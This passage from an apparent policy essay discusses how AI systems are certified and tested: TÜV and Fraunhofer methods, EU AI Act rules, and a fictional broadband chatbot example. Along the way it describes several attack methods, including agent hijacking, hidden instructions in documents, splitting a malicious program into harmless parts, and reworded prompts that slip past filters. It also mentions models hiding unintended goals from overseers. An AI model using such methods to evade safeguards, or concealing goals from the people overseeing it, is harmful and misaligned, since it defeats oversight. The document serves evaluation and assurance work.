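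The same reasoning could set an upper limit for a dangerous ability. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts, a tester would need 299 independent attempts without a success. Those attempts would have to be a random sample of what future attackers will try, and nobody knows how to draw one. Schweighofer and colleagues do not cover models that lack a specific intended use, which they leave to future work.

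TÜV Austria also interviews staff, reads documents and inspects the model before it issues a certificate. It then does a monitoring audit each year and recertifies the system after three years. The statistical results apply only to the exact version the auditors tested.

The certificate means that a system meets TÜV Austria's own catalogue of requirements. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) states that the scheme is not accredited and is not the official assessment that the AI Act requires for some high-risk systems. It also notes that the full catalogue is not public, so other auditors cannot use it directly. This limits outside scrutiny, although the published description of the method is detailed enough for a statistician to criticise.

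The certificate's advantage is that it is available now. Ten days after the German TÜV companies announced their joint programme, TÜV Austria's joint venture TRUSTIFAI told companies that they need not wait for future schemes (APA-OTS, *Vertrauenswürdige KI*, 2026). Customers may soon have to compare TÜV certificates based on different criteria.

### Security tests for applications built on language models

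A model can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still be easy to manipulate. TÜV Austria's technical inspection therefore covers protection against manipulation, and the German AI Assurance module tests responses to unexpected inputs. Schweighofer and colleagues expect developers to plan for attacks that extract information from a model or trick it into a wrong answer, and to follow public databases of known attacks. They also want separate security certification for systems with serious security risks.

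A tester of an application built on a language model, such as an assistant that reads customers' emails, would try to make it reveal private data or misuse its tools. One method is agent hijacking, which CAISI tried on DeepSeek's models. The tester should also examine each layer of protection separately. Schweighofer and colleagues list failing to test input filters on their own among the typical mistakes they find.

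Suppose the filter stops 90% of attacks and the model refuses 90% of those that get through. Only 1% then succeed. If the company later switches to a model that refuses nothing, the success rate rises to 10%, even though the filter hasn't changed. A tester who measured only the combined 1% success rate could not have predicted the increase.

These tests are useful to the company that runs the assistant, which can remove the assistant's access to payments or customer records if it fails. They are weaker evidence about the underlying model, which other people may run without the same filter.

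### A certified developer whose model fails

Suppose a frontier developer receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in March. The developer's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 65% on a hacking benchmark. In June, its new model scores 80%.

The certificate can still be valid. The auditors examined how the developer manages risk, and the new model may not have existed when they visited. The result may even show that the management system works, because the developer ran the test its policy required and found the danger before release.

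The certificate depends on how the company responds. The company has followed its procedure if it adds the safeguards, tests them and records the decision, but not if a manager ignores the result and releases the model anyway. An auditor might discover this breach the following March, nine months after the test, or might miss it by sampling other decisions.

The hardest case is a company that formally raises its limit to 85% and writes down its reasons. An auditor could question how it reached that decision and whether the right people approved it. But ISO/IEC 42001 contains no limit for hacking ability, so the company might keep its certificate and release the model without the extra safeguards.

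Certifiers can reply that a test result is of little use unless someone has to act on it. An organisation without a proper procedure might test one model carefully and forget to test the next, or its staff might find a dangerous ability but lack the authority to delay the release. Schweighofer and colleagues, whose own scheme centres on testing, support this view. They call it an illusion that performance tests alone could settle an AI system's risks, and consider a management framework such as ISO/IEC 42001 necessary too.

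I think that reply is right, particularly about the security of model weights and the power to stop a release, which depend heavily on how a company organises itself.

ISO/IEC 42001 gives auditors a reason to examine both if the scope includes them. A customer who wants to know what the model can do still needs the test report. The certificate's scope and the statement of applicability would then help the customer check whether the auditors looked at the team that ran the test.

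## What do Fraunhofer and other applied-research institutes add?

A certifier needs criteria to check against, and many AI products have no agreed criteria. Applied-research institutes do much of the work of writing them, often with public money. Fraunhofer IAIS, the institute for intelligent analysis and information systems near Bonn, is a useful example because its method is public.

The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft had 76 institutes, almost 32,000 staff and a yearly budget of €3.4 billion in early 2025, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025). Contract research made up €3.0 billion of that, but this includes publicly funded projects, so the figure doesn't show how much industry pays. IAIS had about 380 employees and had just created a separate department for AI assurance. North Rhine-Westphalia's AI programme supports the institute's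 work on test criteria and tools. IAIS provides its assessment catalogue for free and offers companies assessments of their AI systems.

### The assessment catalogue, applied to a chatbot

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) sets out the method in about 160 pages. The German original dates from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Developers can use the guideline to document a product, and assessors can use it to check that documentation or plan their own tests.

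*Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt et al., 2024) extends the method to products built on general-purpose models. It briefly mentions a chatbot that helps people fix an internet connection. Suppose a broadband company builds such a chatbot on another developer's language model. The company and its figures are fictional.

The company starts with a profile of the system that covers its function, its inputs and outputs, who supervises it and where it should not be used. This chatbot reads the customer's messages and the status of the line, suggests repairs and can restart the router. It passes difficult cases to a technician. The company does not allow its use for customers whose emergency alarm depends on the line.

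The company also has to define the application domain, as in TÜV Austria's scheme. A question about a flashing red light is inside the domain, but one about a cake recipe (Mock and colleagues' example) is outside it.

Next, the assessor rates how much damage a failure could do in each of six dimensions.

| Dimension | Possible failure | Protection need |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Customers who write poor German get worse advice | Medium |
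| Autonomy and control | A customer cannot get past the chatbot to a technician | Medium |
| Transparency | A customer cannot tell why the chatbot suggested a restart | Low |
| Reliability | Wrong advice leaves a household offline for a day | Medium |
| Safety and security | An attacker gets the chatbot to restart strangers' routers | High |
| Data protection | The chatbot reveals another customer's address | High |

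The assessor can skip a dimension rated low, which here is transparency. The need for reliability can never be rated low because, as Poretschkin and colleagues point out, a program that gave random answers would do just as well if wrong answers did no harm. The ratings depend heavily on the profile. If the company had not excluded customers with emergency alarms, wrong advice could lead to an injury, and the need for reliability would be high.

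The company then sets targets, measurable where possible. The catalogue sets no general pass marks because a mark that suits one product would be too strict or too lax for another. Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate this with the BLEU score, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a machine translation matches a human one. In an example from Germany's standardisation roadmap for AI, a translation program should score at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. The broadband company might require its chatbot to solve 90% of test faults and to reveal no customer's data in 1,000 attempts to extract it.

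To meet the targets, the company applies measures to the data, the AI component, the software around it and daily operation. It might remove names from old support chats before training on them, adjust the model's instructions, filter its answers and have staff review a sample of conversations every month. Depending on the measure, the company has to supply a written explanation, a test report or a description of the process.

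Suppose the chatbot solves 460 of 500 recorded faults, or 92%. This is above the target but would fail the 5% rule in TÜV Austria's example, because a chatbot with a true success rate of 90% would do at least this well about 8% of the time. The assessor can rely on the company's own test results or run independent tests, which Poretschkin and colleagues say give a higher level of assurance.

The company also has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. If none of the 1,000 attempts extracts data, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of similar attempts would succeed. With 2,000 attempts a year, that still allows for up to six leaks. The company could make a much stronger case by giving the chatbot access only to the record of the customer who has logged in, because it would then have no other customer's record to reveal.

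Finally, the assessor weighs the dimensions against one another. A stricter privacy filter might also block some ordinary questions and reduce the share of solved faults to 88%. The assessor can accept a missed target if the gap is reasonably small and unavoidable. This flexibility makes sense for a catalogue that has to cover many products, but it could lead two competent assessors to different verdicts on the same chatbot.

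The catalogue normally assumes that an application contains one AI component, but many chatbots now use a second model to screen messages. An assessor can examine the two models separately, but the catalogue does not address how they interact. A tester would need further methods to find out which attacks get past both.

The catalogue's length is another problem. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) describes it as the most comprehensive guideline of its kind but cumbersome, because a developer who wants to check every measure for data has to consult all six dimensions. IAIS has since tried to spread the paperwork over the development process. *Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer et al., 2026) describes how BITMARCK, an IT company that serves German health insurers, introduced this approach. Its developers document their choices in "decision records" as they make them, so they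 don't have to reconstruct the reasons before an audit.

### MISSION KI, a shorter standard for low-risk AI

The federal government funded a simpler version for start-ups and smaller companies. Germany's academy of science and engineering, acatech, ran the project, MISSION KI, from May 2023 to December 2025. IAIS worked on it with the consultancy PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the electrical engineering association VDE, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and CertifAI.

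The project set out to define a voluntary quality label, according to acatech's *MISSION KI*. In November 2025 the partners presented a voluntary standard and an online portal that companies can use to assess themselves. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) says the standard covers systems below the high-risk threshold in the EU's AI Act. The partners hope that companies will show the results to investors and use them in bids for public contracts.

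OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, explains the scoring. The standard starts with six broad values, similar to the dimensions in IAIS's catalogue. It breaks these down into criteria, then indicators, then "observables" that an assessor can check. Each observable gets a grade from A to D, and the assessor combines the grades for each criterion. Where the protection need is high, only an A is enough.

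If the broadband company's chatbot got a B for protecting personal data, it would therefore fail. This rule is firmer than the original catalogue's, but the company can award the grades itself, and outside validation is optional. The standard also does not quantify the remaining risk, so a customer could not tell from a pass whether to expect six leaks a year or none. A pass applies only to the version the company assessed. It lapses if the company changes the chatbot's purpose or significantly changes the system, which would presumably include replacing the language model.

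Self-assessment may still be proportionate for a chatbot that repairs internet connections, and grading can make a company notice that it has never tested for leaks.

### Fraunhofer's work on language models

Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern* (2023) presents the institute's own software tools for benchmarking, fuzzing and estimating how uncertain a model is about its answers. Fuzzing means feeding a program many altered inputs to find ones that make it fail. For example, a tester could misspell a customer's question in a thousand ways to see when a chatbot starts to give wrong advice. The same technique can help test a frontier model's safeguards, since small changes in wording sometimes get a harmful request past a filter.

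According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*, IAIS is also developing software for an unnamed international technology company to find and reduce bias in the training data for language models. This work gives IAIS deeper access than most outside assessors of frontier models get. But IAIS does not report how much bias the software found or whether the resulting models treated people more fairly, so the project is better evidence that a company trusts IAIS than of how well the method works.

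Some Fraunhofer staff train language models themselves, and few traditional testing bodies have such staff. Schlotthauer (2026), a group leader at the Fraunhofer institute for integrated circuits, describes SOOFI, a European reasoning model that has been in training since March 2026 on more than 1,000 Nvidia processors. This experience helps with evaluation because people who have trained a model have a better idea of how test questions get into the training data or how a bad setting can lower a score.

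### Test fields for robots, and a guideline from Japan

The EU's four Testing and Experimentation Facilities give developers somewhere to try products before selling them. There is one each for farming and food, health care, manufacturing, and cities. The farming facility, agrifoodTEF, offers services from several organisations, including the French metrology institute LNE.

LNE can test a weeding robot in two ways. The first is a test on data, which uses images with known answers, just as LNE's speech tests use reference transcripts. agrifoodTEF's *Evaluation of AI solutions performance based on testing datasets* lists accuracy, precision, recall and response time among the measures. Precision is the share of plants marked as weeds that are weeds, and recall is the share of all weeds that the robot finds.

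Suppose a strip of field contains 100 weeds, and the robot marks 90 plants, of which 81 are weeds. Its precision is 90% and its recall 81%, so it would destroy nine crop plants and leave 19 weeds standing. Losing nine plants hardly matters in a wheat field but would be expensive if they were young vines. A tester who knows farming can tell whether precision or recall needs the stricter target.

For a physical test, the company takes the robot to LNE's site at Trappes. The process takes three to twelve months from planning to report, according to agrifoodTEF's *Performance evaluation of AI and robotics based on physical testing environments*. That is reasonable for a machine that a farmer will use for years, but too slow for a frontier model. LNE also adapts the procedure and metrics to each customer, which makes the report more useful to that company but harder for a buyer to compare with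 reports on other robots.

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), which includes the country's metrology institute, first published its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* in 2020. The guideline separates the qualities users care about, such as safety, performance and fairness, from those developers can control directly, such as the coverage of the training data and the stability of the trained model. The more safety a product needs, the more thoroughly its developers have to work on the qualities they control.

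Developers of a camera that detects pedestrians might list three kinds of weather, two light levels and four types of road, then check whether they have enough images of each of the 24 combinations, including rare ones such as snow at night on a country road. AIST's approach is more helpful than a general demand for "representative data" because developers can see which images are missing. But it requires a complete list of conditions, which is difficult to imagine for a model that answers questions on any subject.

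The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) also works on test methods. In a 2025 overview article, its researcher André Meyer-Vitali reviewed existing standards and catalogues and found no uniform set of criteria for checking whether an AI system is trustworthy. The article contains no test results.

### The distance from frontier risks

The chatbot example shows how much these methods differ from a test for dangerous capabilities. Requests for malware and requests for cake recipes are both outside the chatbot's domain. A good assessor checks that the chatbot refuses both, but has no reason to find out how well the malware would have worked. Evaluators of frontier models try to find that out, preferably with the filters switched off.

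Mock and colleagues list malicious code and personalised fraud among the risks of general-purpose models. But they want assessors to judge every risk in the context of a particular application, because they think nobody can prove a model trustworthy for all uses.

Fink and colleagues define the dimension "autonomy and control" as people keeping the final say and being able to question or reverse the system's decisions. For the chatbot, this means that a customer can reach a technician. This is less relevant to loss of control than the dimension's name suggests. People who worry about losing control of a frontier model want to know whether it would pursue a goal that its developers did not intend and hide this from the person with the final say, who would then not know there was a reason to overrule it.

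Mock and colleagues mention agents that develop unexpectedly, but consider upheaval at work and deliberate misinformation "more concrete" than the risk of extinction from AI. That view was common in early 2024. It is a less convincing reason to skip such tests in 2026, now that the British and American institutes have seen models complete simulated attacks on company networks by themselves.

The catalogue's structure is easier to transfer to frontier AI than its content. A frontier developer could apply the structure to the risk that a novice gets help with a biological weapon by setting a target, listing its safeguards, having experts attack them and arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. But an attack success rate below 0.3%, which might be tolerable for leaked addresses, could be far too high when one success might kill thousands of people. The catalogue leaves its users to decide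 how much risk is acceptable, which is probably the hardest part to agree on for a frontier model.

Applied-research institutes have more to offer through their knowledge of industry. Fraunhofer researchers can talk to the companies that use AI. Kutz, Göbels and colleagues did this for *KI-Zertifizierung und Absicherung im Kontext des EU AI Act*, interviewing eight experts from different industries about certification. Eight interviews are too few to show what industry as a whole wants, but the same contacts could help with frontier tests. Engineers who know how a factory or a power company works could build a more realistic target than the undefended network that Kimi K3 attacked, and estimate how much damage an intruder would do.

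Applied-research institutes would still need a partner that knows how to bring out a model's full ability. DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, called for a separate German AI safety institute to follow the technology and its risks and advise the government, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026). Germany has since decided to create an institute, which could run the models while Fraunhofer engineers build the factory network for the models to attack.

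## Can a model with no fixed purpose be certified?

The assessor of the broadband company's chatbot began with a profile of what it does, who uses it and where it shouldn't be used. The underlying language model has no such profile, because its developer cannot list everything customers will ask of it. Other customers might use it to draft contracts, write software or make up bedtime stories. A testing body can still certify the chatbot and test the model for particular dangers, such as help with hacking, but neither result would justify a general safety mark for the model.

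### What testers lose without a purpose

Testers can use a clinical thermometer's intended purpose to work out which conditions matter. They can also use it to identify the main hazard, an unnoticed fever, which helps them justify the pass mark.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) finds the same dependence in AI. When developers train a model for one task, evaluators have an obvious target, a limited range of inputs and known answers that let others repeat the test. The paper argues that evaluators have none of these advantages with a general-purpose model, because its developers trained it to predict missing words rather than to do a particular job. Evaluators then have to measure broad abilities such as reasoning, which are often only weakly related to performance in real work.

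Reproducibility is less of a problem than this suggests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes measured scores within two points of one another on school arithmetic after correcting their software. It is harder to make up for the missing target and limits.

TÜV Austria can test a program that inspects photographs of metal parts because the factory produces a population of real parts, from which the tester can draw a random sample. Nobody can draw such a sample of a general-purpose model's future uses, because many of its customers haven't thought of them yet. The number of possible inputs doesn't explain the difference. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of different 1,000-token prompts has 5,001 digits, while the number of possible greyscale photographs with a million pixels has more than 2.4 million.

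The developer could sample last month's conversations instead. Suppose users ask about drug doses in one conversation in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of including none of these (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). If the service handles 100 million conversations a day, it would still give untested advice on doses in 10,000 of them.

A developer can't solve the problem just by writing down a purpose, such as "help with lawful office work", because product law usually requires makers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse too. A kettle maker, for example, has to consider a child pulling the cord. An experienced engineer can list most of the ways people misuse kettles, but the misuse of a general-purpose model is as open-ended as its use.

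Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should target uses and their effects. Rules for a model can only refer to what its many uses have in common, which is mostly technical properties such as size and computing power. These properties reveal little about whether a job applicant gets fair treatment or a legal document contains invented cases. The argument is less convincing for a model that can attack a company network by itself. Every product built on the model may have that ability, and a thief who copies the weights gets it without any product.

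### Two sets of rules in the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates models and systems separately. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the Act's explanation that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Unlike the rules for models, the rules for high-risk systems resemble those for thermometers.

| | High-risk AI system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
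|---|---|---|
| What brings it under the rules | Its purpose, such as ranking job applicants | Its capabilities or its impact |
| Who assesses it | The provider or a notified body | The provider, under the European Commission's supervision |
| How a provider can show compliance | Harmonised standards, once they exist | The Code of Practice or another adequate method |
| When the rules apply | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |

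A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring. Under Article 43, providers assess most of these systems themselves, although biometric systems such as face recognition may need a notified body. AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, generally follows the procedures in those laws, which often involve a notified body. So even for high-risk AI, the TÜV companies are guaranteed a role in only part of the market.

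Providers are supposed to rely on harmonised standards, European technical standards that the Commission requests and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported in January that the committee writing the AI standards, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, had missed its 2025 target. The researchers used Fraunhofer's catalogue to assess a program that reads emotions from faces, but warned that this did not replace the legal procedure, partly because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard.

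The delay can affect who does the testing. Under Article 43, the provider of a face recognition system can choose to assess the system itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications set by the Commission. Without either, it needs a notified body, which has to judge the system against the more general wording of the law.

The EU has also postponed the deadlines, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026 *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on safety tests for AI agents, still described these dates as expected. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July. The delay gives the standards committee time to finish, but it may also prolong the wait for testing bodies like LNE, whose customers were already unsure what they would have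 to prove.

The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists providers' basic duties, which include documenting the model's capabilities and limitations and publishing a summary of the training data. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers. No notified body takes part, and the model does not get a CE mark.

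Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about a model or access to it, or order its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. That power is probably the clearest legal opening for a European testing body that wants to work on frontier models.

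Both sets of rules apply when somebody gives a model a high-risk purpose. If a company builds a language model into a recruitment tool, the tool has to meet the high-risk requirements. An employer that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, with a provider's duties. This is a sensible way to deal with models that have no fixed purpose, but it makes the employer responsible for a model that it did not train and usually cannot inspect.

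### What the Code says about outside evaluators

The Act places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. Providers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they meet these duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety and security chapter for models "and not AI systems", but they recognise that context matters, including the software that other companies may build the model into.

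Signing the Code is voluntary. Article 55(2) lets signatories rely on it until a harmonised standard is published, but *Boiling the Frog* notes that this does not give them a presumption of conformity. As of May 2026, the Commission had not yet requested a harmonised standard for these models.

The Code gives testers a list of hazards in place of a purpose. Signatories must always assess four of these hazards: large-scale cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

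Providers must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless they have shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one or cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025). The second exception could excuse many providers as long as few organisations can do the evaluations.

Evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security rules. The provider must give them adequate access, including to the model versions with the fewest safeguards. The Code does not require accreditation, so a small research group with the right skills could qualify without any, and a TÜV company would need more than its existing accreditations to qualify.

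### Which models need the stricter tests?

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter and each token of training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would then need about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

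and would cross the threshold. Authorities can check this number fairly easily, but it is the kind of technical proxy that Wang and colleagues want regulators to use sparingly. It doesn't show whether the model knows any virology.

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a more direct approach with two triggers. Capability benchmarks would measure how much a model can do, and safety benchmarks would measure harmful behaviour, such as complying with a request for weapon instructions. Vanschoren wants both because a model with modest general ability may still be dangerous in one field. The study was written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre but gives the author's opinion, not the Commission's.

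Vanschoren suggests two tiers of testing to limit the cost. Every general-purpose model would undergo cheap capability tests and a check for signs of manipulation and loss of control. Models above a capability threshold, and those intended for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis, would also undergo targeted tests for weapons, hacking and other risks.

The first tier could let through the kind of model that worries Vanschoren. A small model released for general use might be poor at most subjects but unusually good at virology. It could stay below the capability threshold, show no sign of manipulation and never take the biology test. The exception for high-risk fields wouldn't apply, because it depends on a specific intended use. Adding screening questions to the first tier, with a few on each of the Code's four risks, would close much of this gap.

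Vanschoren acknowledges that the benchmarks need work. Tests for cyber risks are fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. One survey found 144 safety evaluations, many of them very specific. AI Luminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard, and many models fail it more than 10% of the time. The failure rate depends on how hard its developers tried to provoke the models, so a certifier could not simply adopt 10% as a pass mark.

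The study suggests updating benchmarks and thresholds every six months. Harmonised standards take years to write, so a standard for frontier models would probably have to set the testing procedure and leave the test questions to a group that can change them quickly.

### Four ways to audit the wrong thing

A good test of one model can still give a false impression of the company behind it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a part as if it were enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways this can happen, which an invented developer with a popular chatbot can illustrate:

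- Portfolio blindness: the auditors test the chatbot thoroughly, but the developer's own researchers use a stronger model that can change code and start computing jobs. Nobody outside the company has tested that one.
- Configuration drift: the auditors test the chatbot without internet access. A month later, the company lets it browse the web and send emails. The model is the same, but the chatbot can now do more damage.
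- Non-compositional safety: the chatbot refuses to write a complete malicious program, so an attacker asks for six harmless-looking parts in separate conversations. If it supplies each part 90% of the time, independently of the others, the attacker gets all six on 0.9⁶, or 53%, of first tries.
- Boundary mismatch: the company protects the chatbot with passwords, usage limits and monitoring, but keeps a copy of the weights on a badly protected research server.

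The last example is realistic. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier companies have had intellectual property related to AI research stolen.

Testing a model without the controls around it can also make the finished product look less safe than it is. A model with worrying abilities may present little risk if those controls are strong.

Certifiers of management systems already deal with the first and last errors when they define a certificate's scope. The third is a bigger departure from product testing, where engineers routinely rely on certified parts. A lift builder, for example, can use a certified brake's rated load in the design. Engineers cannot rely on a model's refusal rate in ordinary chats in the same way, because it may change completely when somebody connects the model to tools.

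These errors help explain why Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover whole companies, including their computing hardware, where unexplained use could reveal a large training run that the auditors didn't know about. A shallower audit can rule out less. At the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system, so they could easily miss problems in the company's other systems. The next level takes months and covers the company's practices more broadly.

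### A finding with a stated boundary

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) discuss outside bodies that governments would license or designate to assess AI, as some American states now plan to do. They propose limiting each finding to a stated evaluation boundary instead of widening the audit. The record should identify the version and its components, the permitted and excluded uses, the people affected, the data and tools, the controls, and whatever the evaluators did not examine.

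For the broadband chatbot, the boundary might be version 2.3 with its filter on, serving German households without emergency alarms. The record might also show that nobody tested the chatbot in Turkish. An Austrian company that wanted to use the same chatbot in German could not automatically rely on the finding. Somebody would have to check whether the differences in customers, equipment or law mattered.

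Under this rule, a developer also could not advertise a whole family of models as verified just because one version had passed in one product.

Brundage and colleagues want conclusions about companies, while Kalkar and colleagues oppose applying findings to a developer "in the abstract". The two positions are easier to reconcile if auditors make specific, clearly bounded claims about the company. They could report, for example, that 11 employees at two named sites were able to copy the weights between March and May, and that each needed a second person's approval.

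Kalkar and colleagues think the need for outside verification depends on how a model is used as well as on the model itself. A model that screens job applicants might need it, while the same model drafting emails might not. This makes sense for the risk of unfair hiring, but not for the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. The email assistant may contain the same dangerous knowledge, and a user who gets past its refusals could obtain it regardless of the assistant's intended use.

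### What the TÜV companies propose

TÜV-Verband and TÜV AI.Lab want traditional testing bodies to take part in frontier testing. According to TÜV-Verband, they call for independent tests, more testing expertise of their own and an internationally binding safety framework in their 2026 white paper. *Frontier-KI*, an article in the German IT magazine *manage it*, describes how evaluators would test models during development and before release, then continue to assess them in operation. They would look at capabilities, safeguards and real conditions of use together. Testing organisations would contribute their knowledge of fields such as industrial plants, transport and energy supply.

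In September, TÜV-Verband asked for a law requiring tests before especially powerful models go on the market. Public authorities could do the testing, or independent organisations with a public mandate. *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026) also reports TÜV's position that involving testers only during development is not enough. These are political demands from an interested party.

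The case for testing before release is strong, particularly for models with published weights, like Kimi K3. But a compulsory test needs a pass mark, or at least a rule about what happens after a bad result. The Code of Practice leaves signatories to define their own risk levels and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and it sets no maximum hacking score. If a TÜV company tested a model against limits chosen by its developer, it would have much the same problem as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor whose client raises its own limit.

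The proposed combination of model evaluation and sector expertise is more promising. Suppose a chemical company wants an AI agent to adjust the valves in its plant. A model evaluator can test how often the agent follows malicious instructions hidden in a maintenance report. An engineer from a TÜV company knows which valve must stay open while the reactor is hot and how much pressure the vessel can withstand. TÜV companies have long experience with pressure vessels because they grew out of associations that inspected steam boilers.

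The engineer might insist on a mechanical relief valve that opens at a set pressure whatever the agent does. The plant's certificate would then depend much less on the model, because the valve would still work if an attacker took control of the agent. This is a good reason to involve sector experts, and doing so is feasible now. The German TÜV companies' joint certificate is also meant for stated uses.

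In TÜV AUSTRIA's *Cybersecurity Incident During AI Evaluation Highlights the Importance of Independent AI Assurance*, Thomas Doms, who runs the company's joint venture TRUSTIFAI, says that evaluating individual models is no longer enough and that the trustworthiness of the whole system matters most. The incident only partly supports this, because it happened during an evaluation and certifying a customer's finished product would not have prevented it. The evaluators needed a secure test environment and a good idea of what the model could do.

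### Testing for a hazard instead of a use

Some safety tests have never depended on a product's intended purpose. EU law classifies chemicals by properties such as toxicity and flammability. Pure ethanol gives off enough vapour to catch fire at about 13 °C, so the supplier has to put a flame symbol on the container whether the buyer wants to make perfume or fuel.

Tests for dangerous capabilities work in a similar way. A model's score on the hacking test ExploitBench does not depend on why a customer bought the model. But the tester has to replace the missing purpose with a scenario that specifies the attacker's skill, tools, time and money, and what counts as success.

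"Can the model help make a biological weapon?" is too vague to test, since a biology textbook might help too. A better question would be whether novices with the model complete a harmless stand-in task at least twice as often as novices with only a search engine. The answer would apply only to people with similar skills and resources. An expert with a laboratory might benefit much more from the model, or might not need it.

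The result also depends on whether anyone thought of the hazard. Water has no hazard symbol, but pouring it on burning oil can cause a fireball. A model could pass tests for all four of the Code's compulsory risks and still recommend dangerous drug doses or rank job applicants unfairly. A general safety mark would lead people to believe, wrongly, that the testers had ruled these out as well.

Certifying many individual uses of a model would not certify the model itself either. Certifiers who approved 500 products built on one model might start to recognise its common faults. But the next product might give the model access to a bank account without supervision, creating risks that the earlier certificates might not cover.

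Chemical suppliers give industrial customers a safety data sheet, which lists the hazards and leaves the customer to work out the precautions for a particular plant. Model evaluators could produce a similar sheet listing the model version, the scenarios they tested and the results. An engineer at a chemical plant could then look up how often an AI agent followed hidden instructions and decide whether to let it move a valve itself or only recommend a change to the operator.

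## Does a result hold when the model changes or recognises the test?

A hazard sheet is useful to the engineer at the chemical plant only while the plant runs the model that the evaluators tested. Thermometer makers avoid this problem through type testing, in which a laboratory tests a few units and applies the result to every later unit of the same design. That works if the later units match the tested ones, the test stays valid with repeated use, and the product behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Testers can't assume that any of these conditions holds for a frontier model.

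### A three-month test and a 69-day release cycle

agrifoodTEF says LNE's physical tests of robots take three to twelve months. In 2026 Anthropic replaced its most capable public models in less time than that. METR (2026) published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November, 69 days later. If LNE had started a three-month test of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it would have reported about three weeks after Mythos 5.2 came out. At the same rate, five newer versions would have come out before a twelve-month test finished. Versions can also differ a lot, and METR considered Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable results.

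The comparison is a little unfair to LNE, because its tests involve bringing a machine to Trappes and driving it over obstacles, which testing a language model doesn't require. METR tested Mythos 5.1 in ten working days, but ran only a few tests. The British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 in about a week, but only for hacking.

An evaluator who starts before release may also be testing an unfinished model. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released it, and in a later report METR calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early". To apply the findings to the released model, a reader would need to know how the two versions differed.

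The product can change even if the model doesn't. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A tester who measured how often Fable blocks hacking requests would learn little about Mythos. The system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before a conversation) can also affect results. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. A developer can quickly rewrite those instructions without giving the model a new version number.

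### Which changes need a new test?

Certifiers have long dealt with changing products. They make yearly surveillance visits and rely on makers to report changes. In an EU type examination, the maker must tell the notified body about any modification that could affect whether the product meets the law, and the body decides whether to test again. A new colour for a kettle wouldn't matter, but a new thermostat probably would.

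The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment for high-risk systems after a "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and assessed at the outset don't count as substantial.

Yearly visits are reasonable for checking how a company manages risk, since the people with the power to stop a release don't change every month. They are too slow for the models. A certifier could instead agree with the developer in advance on what each kind of change requires:

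| Change | Possible response |
|---|---|
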